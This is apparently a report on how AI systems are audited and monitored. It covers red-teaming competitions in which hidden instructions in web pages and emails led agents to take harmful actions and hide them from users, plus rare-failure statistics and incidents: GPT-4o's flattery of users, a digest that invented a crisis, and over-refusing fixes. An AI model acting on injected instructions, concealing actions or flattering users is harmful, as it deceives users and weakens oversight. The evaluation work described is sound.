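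The last stage, field testing, is meant to measure how often people run into a failure. NIST expected field testing with many people to show what they were actually exposed to and how often it helped or harmed them, but nineteen field testers are far too few to measure a rare harm.

### The agent competition and its successor

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger exercise, which Gray Swan ran with the UK's AISI from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants tried to make AI agents break their deployers' rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. The agents used simulated tools, so no real patient was at risk.

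Gray Swan (2025) kept the models anonymous and released the scenarios in four waves. An automated judge ruled on each submission, and participants could appeal to human experts. Dziemian and colleagues describe a follow-up competition with a harder task. In 32 of its 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and also gave the user a final reply that didn't reveal it.

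| | 2025 competition | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In 2025, participants broke every model on every type of behaviour they targeted. Instructions hidden in material the agent read, such as a web page or an email, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for requests participants typed directly. An auditor who only chats with an agent would therefore miss the more successful kind of attack.

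Success rates depend on the contest's rules as well as on the models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* notes that OpenAI's o3 joined late, which may have inflated its rate, presumably because participants had improved by then. Prizes for the total number of successes also reward participants for repeating attacks that work. The rate also depends on whether it is calculated from all attempts or only from those submitted for judging. In the follow-up, participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack, and 3.2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of submissions.

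In the follow-up, attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Participants still broke Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. The difference in rates would help a company choose between the two models, but the 13 scenarios would matter more to a company deciding whether to let an agent read strangers' emails and also make payments.

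A skilled attacker with the same information as the participants could exceed the success rates that Dziemian and colleagues report, because many participants were inexperienced and their failed attempts lower the average. Dziemian and colleagues therefore go too far when they call these rates an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, on the grounds that participants had more information than most real attackers.

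Neither competition was fully independent of the companies whose models it tested. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped sponsor the first. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the second, and staff from three of them co-wrote the paper. Hiding the models' names kept participants from favouring a company, but a sponsor could still have influenced which scenarios were chosen.

### From a successful attack to a repeatable test

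Running the same attack again is the natural way to check a vendor's claim that it has fixed a fault. Park and colleagues interviewed four people who evaluate AI systems in e-commerce. One asked whether she could replay a successful attack after a fix "to reproduce the same conditions", and another described a regular cycle of testing, fixing, rerunning and comparing. Software engineers call this a regression test, a check that an old fault hasn't come back.

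Park and colleagues list what the record of an attack should contain for this to work:

- the attacker's goal and the full sequence of messages
- the relevant context
- the basis for judging whether the attack succeeded
- which parts an AI assistant wrote, and what the human tester accepted or changed
- the versions of the tested system and of any AI that helped to attack or grade it

If a hospital's chatbot fails 12 times in March and four times in June, the vendor may have improved it, or the auditor may have switched to a grader that misses more failures. The auditor can check by running the June grader on the March replies. Park and colleagues propose this kind of replay but did not test it, and they studied a chatbot they had built themselves.

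Long attacks are harder to rerun, for the same reason that recorded drives are. If the chatbot answers the colleague's third message differently after the fix, her fourth may no longer make sense. If the attack then fails, the fix may have worked, or the script may no longer fit the conversation.

The auditor could keep the old conversation through the 39th reply and have the new version answer only the last message. This tests the final step under the original conditions, but a real attacker might no longer get that far. She should also have a tester pursue the same goal from the start, adapting to the new version's replies.

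A fix can also pass the test by making the chatbot refuse legitimate requests. A chatbot that refuses every question about appointments won't leak a diagnosis, but patients can't find out when to come in. The auditor should run ordinary requests alongside the old attacks and count wrongful refusals as failures, as NIST did when it counted withheld information as a guardrail violation.

### Patching the examples

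A vendor can use last year's audit report to block the exact messages in known attacks without fixing the weakness they exploit. If it does, a perfect score on the rerun attacks would show only that those messages no longer work.

An auditor can test whether a fix works beyond the examples the vendor has seen by holding some attacks back. Suppose testers find 60 attacks that work on the hospital's chatbot, and the auditor gives the vendor 40 and keeps 20. If 2 of the 40 and 15 of the 20 still work after the fix, the vendor has patched the examples it saw but not the underlying weakness.

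She should keep each group of similar attacks in one pile, because many successful attacks are near copies of one another. In the follow-up competition, one group of 63 almost identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. If she split such a group between the piles, a narrow patch would stop the attacks in both and look like a general repair.

Gray Swan turned successful attacks from the 2025 competition into a benchmark of 4,700 attacks and planned a private leaderboard to discourage this kind of overfitting. For the follow-up, the organisers published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, and failed on every closed model. An outsider who ran those 95 attacks on the same closed models would expect them all to fail again, and so would learn nothing about the models' security.

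Passing a test built from old attacks is also stronger or weaker evidence of safety depending on which model the attacks first worked against. Attacks that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that had worked against Qwen succeeded on Opus. A collection of attacks built from weak models could therefore make a stronger model look safe when it isn't.

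Even a well-kept secret set goes out of date, so the fuller reply to the objection is to bring in new testers each time. CAISI, the US government centre that helped analyse the follow-up, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that human competitions are particularly useful for models that already resist known attacks. Gray Swan and its partners planned quarterly updates with new scenarios.

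Programs can supply some of the new attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of a new AI model using Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Gray Swan collected 85 real agent sessions and replayed each on the new model, inserting a new attack from Shade partway through. This varies the attacks while keeping the situations fixed. But Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models, so another company's model might look safer than it is because Shade has had less training against it.

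Using new testers creates a similar problem, because a few skilled people can account for much of what an exercise finds. In the follow-up, four of the five main groups of near-identical attacks each came from a single person. If the hospital's second exercise attracts weaker testers, the chatbot will appear to have improved. To guard against this, the auditor can have the new testers attack both the old and the new version, in random order and without knowing which is which. If they break the old version 30 times and the new one 28 times with the same effort, the fix has achieved little, even if the new version does well on last year's attacks.

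## How many cases are enough, and what can be concluded from them?

Suppose an auditor replays 3,000 patient messages through the hospital's chatbot and finds no dangerous reply. She can estimate an upper limit on how often the chatbot gives one, but she can't conclude that it never does.

### When no failures appear

If the chatbot fails at rate p and the cases are independent, the chance that n cases produce no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. At any higher rate, n cases would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/n.

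| Independent cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

Sheahan and Carroll use this rule for their 100,000 WildChat conversations. The last row calls for far more conversations than the 1.3 million that Deployment Simulation used across four models. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

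The 3/n rule also assumes that the auditor would recognise a failure from a single example. Williams and colleagues were looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had described yet, and assumed that their audit would notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds, since each one is another chance to miss something. For about 700,000 conversations, 3/n is 0.0004%, but under these assumptions they could rule out only new kinds that occurred in more than about 0.003% of conversations. An auditor who tests for 20 known failures also has to allow for the number of failures, and needs a bound of about 6/n for each to have 95% confidence in all 20 bounds together.

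A test that finds no failures can be strong evidence about common failures but almost useless for rare ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates the strength of this evidence for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. If a vendor says it has halved a failure rate of 1%, finding no failures is about 14 times as likely if the vendor is right as if the rate hasn't changed. If the original rate was 0.1%, finding no failures is only 1.3 times as likely, and it would take about 4,600 prompts without a failure to raise that ratio to ten.

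When an audit finds failures, the precision of the estimated failure rate depends mostly on the number of failures. Ten failures in 10,000 independent cases give an estimated rate of 0.1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. To estimate the rate to within a fifth of its value, the auditor needs about 100 failures, which at this rate requires about 100,000 cases.

### Sixteen versions of one patient

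The ChatGPT Health audit collected 960 responses from 60 vignettes, each in 16 versions. These responses aren't independent, because a model that misjudges one version of a vignette about an asthma attack will probably misjudge many of the others.

Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect, which Leslie Kish described in 1965. For m responses per vignette, it is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of total variation that comes from differences between vignettes. Every response adds as much information as a new vignette would if ρ is 0, but if ρ is 1, all 16 versions of a vignette give the same result, and the 960 responses provide only as much information as 60 would.

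With an assumed ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.5 = 8.5, so the 960 responses carry about as much information as 113 independent ones. As *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the confidence interval widens by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect, here 2.9. If the model had made no mistakes, the upper bound on its error rate would be roughly 3/113, or 2.7%, instead of 0.3%.

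Writing more versions of each vignette would barely help. However many versions the auditor writes, a vignette can't count for more than 1/ρ independent cases, which is two in this example, so 60 vignettes can't count for more than 120. The estimate of 113 may itself be too high, because the 60 vignettes describe only 30 medical situations. If all 32 responses about a situation correlate at 0.5, the 960 responses count for about 58 independent cases.

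Measured correlations vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.258 among answers to the same prompt, so its 2,400 answers (20 to each of 120 prompts) were worth about 407 independent ones. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) found a correlation of about 0.74 among maths problems written from the same template. Qiu tested a small language model on 100 problems at a time. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. In the ten-template case, the usual 95% interval, which assumes independence, contained the true score only about half the time.

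For programming tasks from the same software project, Qiu found a median correlation of only 0.034. An auditor therefore shouldn't guess ρ, but can estimate it from a pilot. In the maths test, intervals widened using an estimate from a pilot on 15 separate questions contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time.

Similar cases help an auditor compare versions, because the difficulty of the case is the same on both sides and largely cancels out. *Who Gets Named* makes this point about comparing models on the same prompts, where dividing by the design effect would be a mistake. The 16 versions in the ChatGPT Health audit worked well for measuring the effect of a comment, but they added much less to the estimate of how often the model misjudges a case.

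### When false alarms outnumber failures

A grader's mistakes can hide the true rate of a rare failure. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in 0.1% of cases. The auditor's grader catches 90% of dangerous replies and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. For 100,000 replies, she should expect roughly these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
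| Harmless | 500 | 99,400 | 99,900 |
| Total | 590 | 99,410 | 100,000 |

The observed rate is 0.59%, almost six times the true rate, and about 85% of the flagged replies are harmless. If she knows the grader's sensitivity r and false-positive rate f, she can recover the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (r − f)

In this example, that is (0.5895% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%) = 0.1%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model graders and adds a confidence interval.

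The formula is fragile when failures are rare, because it subtracts two numbers that are nearly equal. If the auditor believes f is 0.45%, she gets a true rate of 0.16%. If she believes it is 0.55%, she gets 0.04%, and at 0.6% the answer is negative. Lee and colleagues' approximate variance formula shows where the uncertainty comes from. With P for the observed failure rate and θ for the true one, it becomes:

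variance = [P(1 − P)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)²

Here n is the number of replies the grader scored, while m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and dangerous replies that people labelled to measure its errors. If n is 100,000, m₀ is 2,000 and m₁ is 100, the middle term accounts for about 98% of the variance, and the standard error is 0.18 percentage points, which is larger than the rate she is trying to measure. Replaying another million messages would hardly reduce that error. Measuring the false-positive rate to within 0.05 percentage points would require people to label about 76,000 harmless replies.

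Having doctors read the 590 flagged replies would be cheaper. If they confirm 90 as dangerous, she can divide 90 by the grader's sensitivity, 0.9, to estimate that there are 100 dangerous replies in total. To measure the sensitivity, she still needs to test the grader on replies already known to be dangerous. Asking the same grader several times adds little, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item provided only as much information as one to two independent ratings.

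Companies that measure rare events in their own products have the same problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warns that small differences in method can change such figures significantly. Pinterest uses a language model to estimate the share of viewed content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, by Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues at Pinterest (2026), calculates that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flagged items false alarms. The team therefore writes the model's instructions mainly to reduce false alarms, as long as the model still catches enough of the real violations.

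An auditor who compares two models can't assume that the grader makes the same errors on both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well a grader could tell right biology answers from wrong ones. The grader scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The correction divides by this score (r − f in the formula above), so at 0.09 it multiplies any error by about 11. In one comparison, correcting both models' results with the grader's error rates for only one of them led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. The same could happen when comparing a chatbot before and after an update, so the auditor should have people label a sample of replies from each version.

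### Sampling risky cases more heavily

If most failures occur in a small group of cases, the auditor can test more of that group and correct for the oversampling afterwards. Suppose a vendor's chatbots received a million messages last month, and a filter marked 50,000 of them as risky because they mention things like chest pain or an overdose. The auditor draws 5,000 messages at random from the marked group and 5,000 from the rest, and doctors check the chatbots' replies to all 10,000.

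| | Messages last month | Sampled | Failures found | Messages each one represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 50,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Ordinary | 950,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 190 |

The raw failure rate in the sample is 101 out of 10,000, or about 1%, which is far too high an estimate for all the messages because half the sample is risky. Weighting each failure by the number of messages it represents gives 100 × 10 + 1 × 190 = 1,190 failures in a million messages, or 0.12%. If the sample rates are correct, she would need about 26,000 randomly drawn messages to get the same precision.

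This works even if the filter is inaccurate, because the filter only affects how likely she is to test each message, and the weights correct for that. With a worse filter, the estimate would still be right on average, but the interval would be wider. Pinterest's system similarly gives each item its own chance of selection. For three kinds of violation, this raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

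The weights can still make the estimate depend heavily on a few cases. The single failure she found among the ordinary messages accounts for 190 of the 1,190 estimated failures. If she had happened to find three, the estimate would have been 1,570. Sampling even fewer ordinary messages would make each failure among them count for more. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderately favouring risky items narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but favouring them very strongly made it nearly three times as wide as it was under the moderate setting.

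Weighting can't correct for cases that had no chance of being selected. If the auditor tests only risky messages, she learns nothing about failures in the other 950,000. She also can't calculate weights for invented patients or red-team attacks unless she knows how often similar cases occur in real use.

Williams and colleagues suggest estimating very rare failures by oversampling users' messages. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) oversamples the model's replies instead. The method alters a model's internal workings to make harmful replies more common, samples from the altered version, and reweights the results to estimate how often the original would give such replies. An auditor who can only send messages to a chatbot can't use this method.

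### Choosing the next case after seeing the last

The calculations so far assume that the auditor follows a sampling plan she fixed in advance. In practice, she may want to follow up on a weakness, or stop once she has seen enough failures. This makes an ordinary significance test unreliable. If she checks the result after every case, she will eventually get a statistically significant result against even a model that meets the standard.

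Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, propose a test that allows for this. They define a failure mode as a group of cases that makes up at least a set share of real use, 5% in their experiments, and on which the model scores below a set threshold. The audit tests two null hypotheses, which are claims that the auditor accepts until the evidence against them is strong enough:

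- The model's null hypothesis is that it has no failure mode. If the auditor rejects this, the model fails the audit.
- The auditor's null hypothesis is that her search will settle on a failure mode within a set number of cases, called her budget. If she rejects this, the model passes.

The test works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with a stake of 1, and before each case she picks a group and bets that the model does badly on it. Suppose the threshold is 85% accuracy and she bets that the true figure is 60%. A wrong answer multiplies her stake by 0.40/0.15, or 2.67. A right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, or 0.71. If the model's accuracy is 85%, the stake stays the same on average, since 0.15 × 2.67 + 0.85 × 0.71 = 1. If the accuracy is higher, the stake shrinks on average.

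So if the model has no failure mode, she can't expect a profit however cleverly she picks groups, and her chance of ever reaching a stake of 20 is at most one in 20. She can therefore check the stake after every case and declare a failure as soon as it reaches 20, without testing further. If five of the first ten answers are wrong, the stake is about 24.

The auditor can declare a failure at any time, but she can't declare a pass until she reaches her budget, because the next group she tries might be the one on which the model fails. Zhou and colleagues proved that before that point, any valid test's chance of correctly declaring a pass is no higher than its permitted error rate, such as 5%. Once she reaches the budget, she starts a second series of bets, this time that the model does well on the groups she picks.

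Zhou and colleagues tested auditing programs on 448 difficult science questions, using a simulated model that was weak in chemistry. Programs that learned from each answer detected the weakness more often than programs that fixed their sampling plan in advance. A program given information about the weakness from the start could detect it in as few as 15 to 25 questions. When the model had no weakness, none of the programs reported one.

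They also audited a real system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing problems and drug use, from clinical notes. Its output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in the worst of its 28 categories. The learning program found cases in the weak categories without being given each case's category.

In the science test, the programs with fixed plans often passed the flawed model. Their passes were statistically valid because the auditor's null hypothesis concerns only her own search. A quick pass can therefore be a sign of a weak search. An auditor who searches poorly keeps picking groups on which the model does well, so she can pass it soon after she reaches her budget, while one who keeps finding the hardest groups needs more cases to pass even a sound model. A pass rules out failure modes in general only if the auditor's search would eventually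 find any that exist.

Even a perfect search of this kind would not find failures confined to rare groups. The new mothers on beta-blockers who might develop sepsis make up one in 10,000 admissions, so a model could miss every one of them and still have no failure mode that covers 5% of cases.

An auditor can measure how reliable her search is by trying it on copies of the system with and without planted faults. Kaur gives a formula for how much a clean result, meaning that she finds no fault, then lowers the odds that the system has one. If she reports a fault in 90% of faulty systems and 10% of sound ones, a clean result lowers the odds by a factor of nine. If she reports one in 90% of faulty systems but also in 85% of sound ones, it lowers them by a factor of only 1.5. A high detection rate alone therefore doesn't make a clean result convincing.

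### What "passed" can mean in a report

A pass can mean that the system scored above an agreed mark, or that the evidence shows its true performance is above that mark. In the earlier example, an application counted polyps correctly in 188 of 200 reports when the pass mark was 95%. It failed by the agreed rule, but its true accuracy could plausibly be from 90% to 97%. The application would need at least 196 correct out of 200 to show with 95% confidence that its true accuracy is above 95%. An application with a true accuracy of 97% would fall short of 196 about 72% of the time. The hospital could reduce this risk by testing more reports, and the auditor should be able to call a result inconclusive.

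For the chatbot at the start of this section, suppose the grader catches 90% of dangerous replies, and doctors confirmed that none of the replies it flagged were dangerous. The upper bound rises slightly, to 3/(3,000 × 0.9), or 0.11%. The vendor could truthfully advertise that its chatbot had passed an independent audit with no dangerous replies, even though, if its chatbots answer a million messages a month, the result is consistent with as many as 1,100 dangerous replies a month.

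A more useful report would state that the auditor replayed 3,000 randomly chosen messages from October through a named version of the chatbot, that doctors confirmed no dangerous replies, and that the rate of dangerous replies to messages like these is probably below 0.11%. A hospital could multiply that rate by the number of messages it receives and decide whether it can accept the risk. The figure wouldn't apply to the next version of the chatbot, to a hospital with very different patients, or to someone trying to make the chatbot fail.

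## What do audits find that monitoring misses, and what does monitoring find that audits miss?

An October audit of the hospital's chatbot can't detect a problem that begins in November, so the hospital has to rely on monitoring until the next audit. But monitoring can measure only what has already happened and been recorded.

### What monitoring measures

Staff can compare this month's inputs with last year's without waiting for outcomes. Banks often do this with the population stability index. They sort the values into bands and add up (q − p) × ln(q/p) across the bands, where p is a band's share of the old data and q its share of the new. Say 70% of the hospital's lactate results used to be normal, 20% raised and 10% very high, and the shares are now 60%, 25% and 15%. The index is 0.015 + 0.011 + 0.020, or about 0.05. By a common rule of thumb, an index under 0.1 means no real change,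 but the share of very high results has risen by half.

The same calculation works on outputs, such as risk scores. It can show that something has changed, but not whether the model has become worse. Staff need outcomes to judge that, and these accumulate slowly. The invented hospital has about 50 sepsis cases a month. If the model's sensitivity fell from 60% to 50%, staff would need about 150 cases, or three months' worth, for an 80% chance of detecting the drop using a test with a 5% false alarm rate.

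Complaints arrive sooner, but they come from an unrepresentative group. Rao and colleagues report that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, and that some don't know they can report a problem. A sudden rise in complaints deserves attention, but a low number is weak evidence that the model is working well.

A company can also have a language model review live conversations. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan. The system gives each customer-service conversation a suspicion score. Because detailed analysis is expensive, it selects the most suspicious conversations, some borderline ones, and some that look harmless or rare, which might reveal new kinds of failure. An independent step then checks each finding against company policy, without information about which model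 wrote the replies. Keeta divides the number of confirmed failures by the total number of conversations, including those not analysed in detail, so its failure rate is a lower bound if the confirmed failures are real.

For their NIST report, Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025. Participants found it hard to detect drift, to combine logs from many machines and to review conversations without invading users' privacy. The correct answers needed to check a model's outputs were often late, expensive or unavailable. Some participants didn't know what to do once a monitor had found something odd. The report documents these difficulties but doesn't measure how many failures practitioners miss because of them.

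### Outcomes that never arrive, or that the model changes

A bank's model approves 600 of 1,000 loan applicants, and 30 of those 600 (5%) default. The bank's dashboard can't show whether the model was right to refuse the other 400, because the bank never learns how many of them would have defaulted. If 200 would have, the model is screening out a much riskier group. If only 20 would have, it is refusing people who are just as reliable as the bank's customers.

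Replaying past cases can't show whether refused applicants would have repaid, because the old records contain no repayment history for them. An auditor can also change one detail of a refused application, such as the postcode, and see whether the decision changes. This can reveal unfair treatment, but it can't show who would have repaid either.

The bank could find out by lending to 40 of the 400 at random. If two default, the estimated default rate among refused applicants is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.6% to 17%. The estimate is imprecise, but it rules out a default rate of 50%. A bank can afford a few bad loans to learn this, but a hospital can't send patients home at random.

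A model can also change the outcome that staff use to judge it. In the earlier example, the sepsis model raised 2,300 alerts in a year, caught 360 cases and missed 240. If nurses respond faster and early antibiotics stop 90 of those 360 patients from meeting the formal criteria for sepsis, the hospital will count those 90 alerts as false alarms. The measured predictive value falls from 16% to 12%, and sensitivity from 60% to 53%, although the model hasn't changed and 90 patients are better off. A manager who saw only the dashboard might switch the alerts off.

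An auditor can avoid this effect by replaying cases from before the hospital introduced the alerts, although those patients may differ from today's. She can also run the model silently, as hospitals did with the Epic Sepsis Model.

### Small groups and situations that have not arisen

Five of the hospital's 50 monthly sepsis patients are on dialysis, and an update cuts the model's sensitivity for them from 60% to 20%. The model now catches one of the five instead of three, which lowers its overall sensitivity from 60% to 56%. The total number of patients it catches each month typically varies by three or four by chance, so the monthly count doesn't reveal a loss of two.

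Staff could track dialysis patients separately, but they would have to think to do so. If they tracked 100 groups with a 5% false-alarm rate each, about five would look bad every month by chance. An auditor who suspects a problem can replay three years of dialysis patients, about 180 people, through the new version in a day. She would expect the new version to catch about 36 of them, compared with 108 for the old one.

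There are many more groups of users to separate when a model is general-purpose. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that teachers planning lessons use a model very differently from software developers. A single failure rate for all users may not be accurate for either group.

Monitoring also can't measure how a model handles an event that has never occurred. If the hospital's laboratory computers have never failed, nobody has seen how the sepsis model scores a ward full of charts without blood results. It might treat every missing result as normal. The auditor can delete the results from 1,000 old charts, replay the charts and see how the scores change. She could also write questions for the chatbot about a drug recall that hasn't happened.

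### Normal-looking output and missing records

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studies an AI assistant that Wu designed and operates. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs, some of which summarise a collection of notes and send the results as messages. One night, a malformed character made some requests fail, and the software saved the error messages where it should have saved findings for a model to summarise. The model turned them into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened, and the assistant sent it as an ordinary digest.

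No detector raised an alarm, and a monitor that counted completed jobs would have recorded a success. To detect the failure, someone had to compare the digest with the notes or know that there was no crisis. An auditor who thought to put error messages among the notes could have found the weakness.

Some failures leave no output to inspect. One of the assistant's daily jobs never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule, so it wrote no log. Similarly, a monitor that counted suicide-crisis banners would not reveal the many that ChatGPT Health failed to show in Mount Sinai's invented cases. Rao and colleagues add that employees may use AI services through personal accounts, which their employer can't see.

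Large AI developers also have gaps in their monitoring. In October 2026, METR reported that outside testers had found activity inside OpenAI that the company wasn't monitoring, and OpenAI then extended its coverage.

### Twenty-two silent incidents

Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the assistant was failing while its automated indicators looked normal. The incidents lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. By the end of the study, the assistant had 4,286 unit tests, which are small automatic checks of the code, and 827 rule checks. Yet a person discovered about 70% of the failures by reading the output and noticing, for example, that a digest seemed shallow or hadn't arrived.

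The 60-day incident was a failing backup. The operating system was blocking both the backup job and some of the tools Wu used to investigate. The blocked tools returned nothing, and the diagnostic software recorded that as normal.

Wu examined whether the assistant's daily audit would have caught the first 15 incidents. This audit is an automatic rule check that the system runs on itself, so it is closer to monitoring than to an independent audit.

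| Result | Incidents, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| The existing checks would have fully prevented it | 0 |
| They would have given a partial warning | 2 |
| The checks added afterwards would largely block a repeat | 13 |
| The checks missed it because nobody had considered that kind of problem | 12 |

Wu concludes that the checks are good at preventing repeat failures but poor at predicting new ones. The 13 supports the first claim, though it depends on Wu's own judgment of what the new checks would block. The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study included an incident only if the automated indicators had stayed normal while the system was failing. This excluded any failure that the checks had prevented. Leaving out failures that the tests caught first also inflates the 70%.

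Wu then deliberately caused 16 failures, ten based on known incidents and six aimed at suspected blind spots. The checks eventually detected all 16, but not on the first run, and Wu added new checks after testing the blind spots. The result therefore has the same weakness as rerunning attacks that a vendor has already patched.

Planting failures was still worthwhile. When Wu broke another new rule as a test, its check still passed. This led to the discovery that 67 checks had been passing for months without running any code.

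The study covers one system over eight weeks. Wu and Claude, which also helped build the assistant and write the paper, classified the incidents without independent reviewers. The list leaves out any failure nobody had noticed by the end, and Wu acknowledges that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive operator. A company with millions of users can't read everything its model writes. Wu has tried having a language model review the previous day's output. The reviewing model found real faults, including a fabrication, but it also wrongly flagged a message as cut short.

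### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was overly agreeable, or sycophantic. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that before the release, the company's standard tests generally looked good and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk and its published guidelines discouraged such behaviour. The company gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts.

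Monitoring of user feedback and internal signals after the release had made the problem clear by Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. Its account doesn't separate what users reported from what staff noticed.

The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model in training. OpenAI believes this probably contributed to the problem, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. If flattery earns more thumbs-up, ratings improve as the model gets worse, which makes them a poor way to monitor it.

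An audit of the updated version that tested for sycophancy would probably have caught the fault. An auditor could describe the same risky business plan in two conversations, once as the user's own idea and once as a stranger's, and compare the advice. But an audit of the previous version would not have found the fault. The faulty version was in full use for only a few days, so a yearly audit would almost certainly have missed it.

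### Three bugs in Claude's servers

In early August 2025, some users reported that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes this to faults in the software that runs the models. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August. One sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English answers, and the other sometimes made the model discard its most probable next word. A routine change on 29 August then made the routing error more common, and in the worst hour the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

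Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, and it tried changes on small groups of users first. None of this revealed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The early complaints looked like normal variation, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic did not open an investigation until late August, when reports had become more frequent and persistent.

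The overall rate also didn't show how many people the bug affected. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. If 0.8% of messages went wrong at random, someone who sent 50 would have about a one in three chance of being affected. The real errors were more concentrated than that, because follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first.

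An outside audit could easily have missed this. Suppose a working server answers 80% of an auditor's questions correctly and a wrong one answers 60%. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the average score falls by 0.16 percentage points. Even if the auditor knew the normal score exactly, she would need about 250,000 independent questions for that drop to reach twice the standard error. If 16% of requests go to the wrong server, the score falls by 3.2 points and about 625 questions are enough.

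The results would also depend on where she sent the questions. On Amazon's cloud platform, the routing error never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it affected fewer than 0.0004%. Testing a separate copy of the model would not have revealed the error, because the fault was in the servers. With access to those servers, she could have sent the same questions to each group of servers and compared the answers. A simple program that scanned English replies would have been more useful than an audit for catching the stray characters. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters before each release, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the live service.

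### New uses and changes after the audit

Users again noticed a decline before Anthropic's tests did in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in the software around the model:

- **Less reasoning by default.** On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of effort that the model puts into a task. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, which it considered a good trade. Users disagreed, and it reversed the change on 7 April.
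- **Lost reasoning.** A change on 26 March was supposed to delete old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, so the model forgot why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- **Shorter answers.** On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the length of replies. Weeks of testing had found no decline, but a wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. The company removed the instruction on 20 April.

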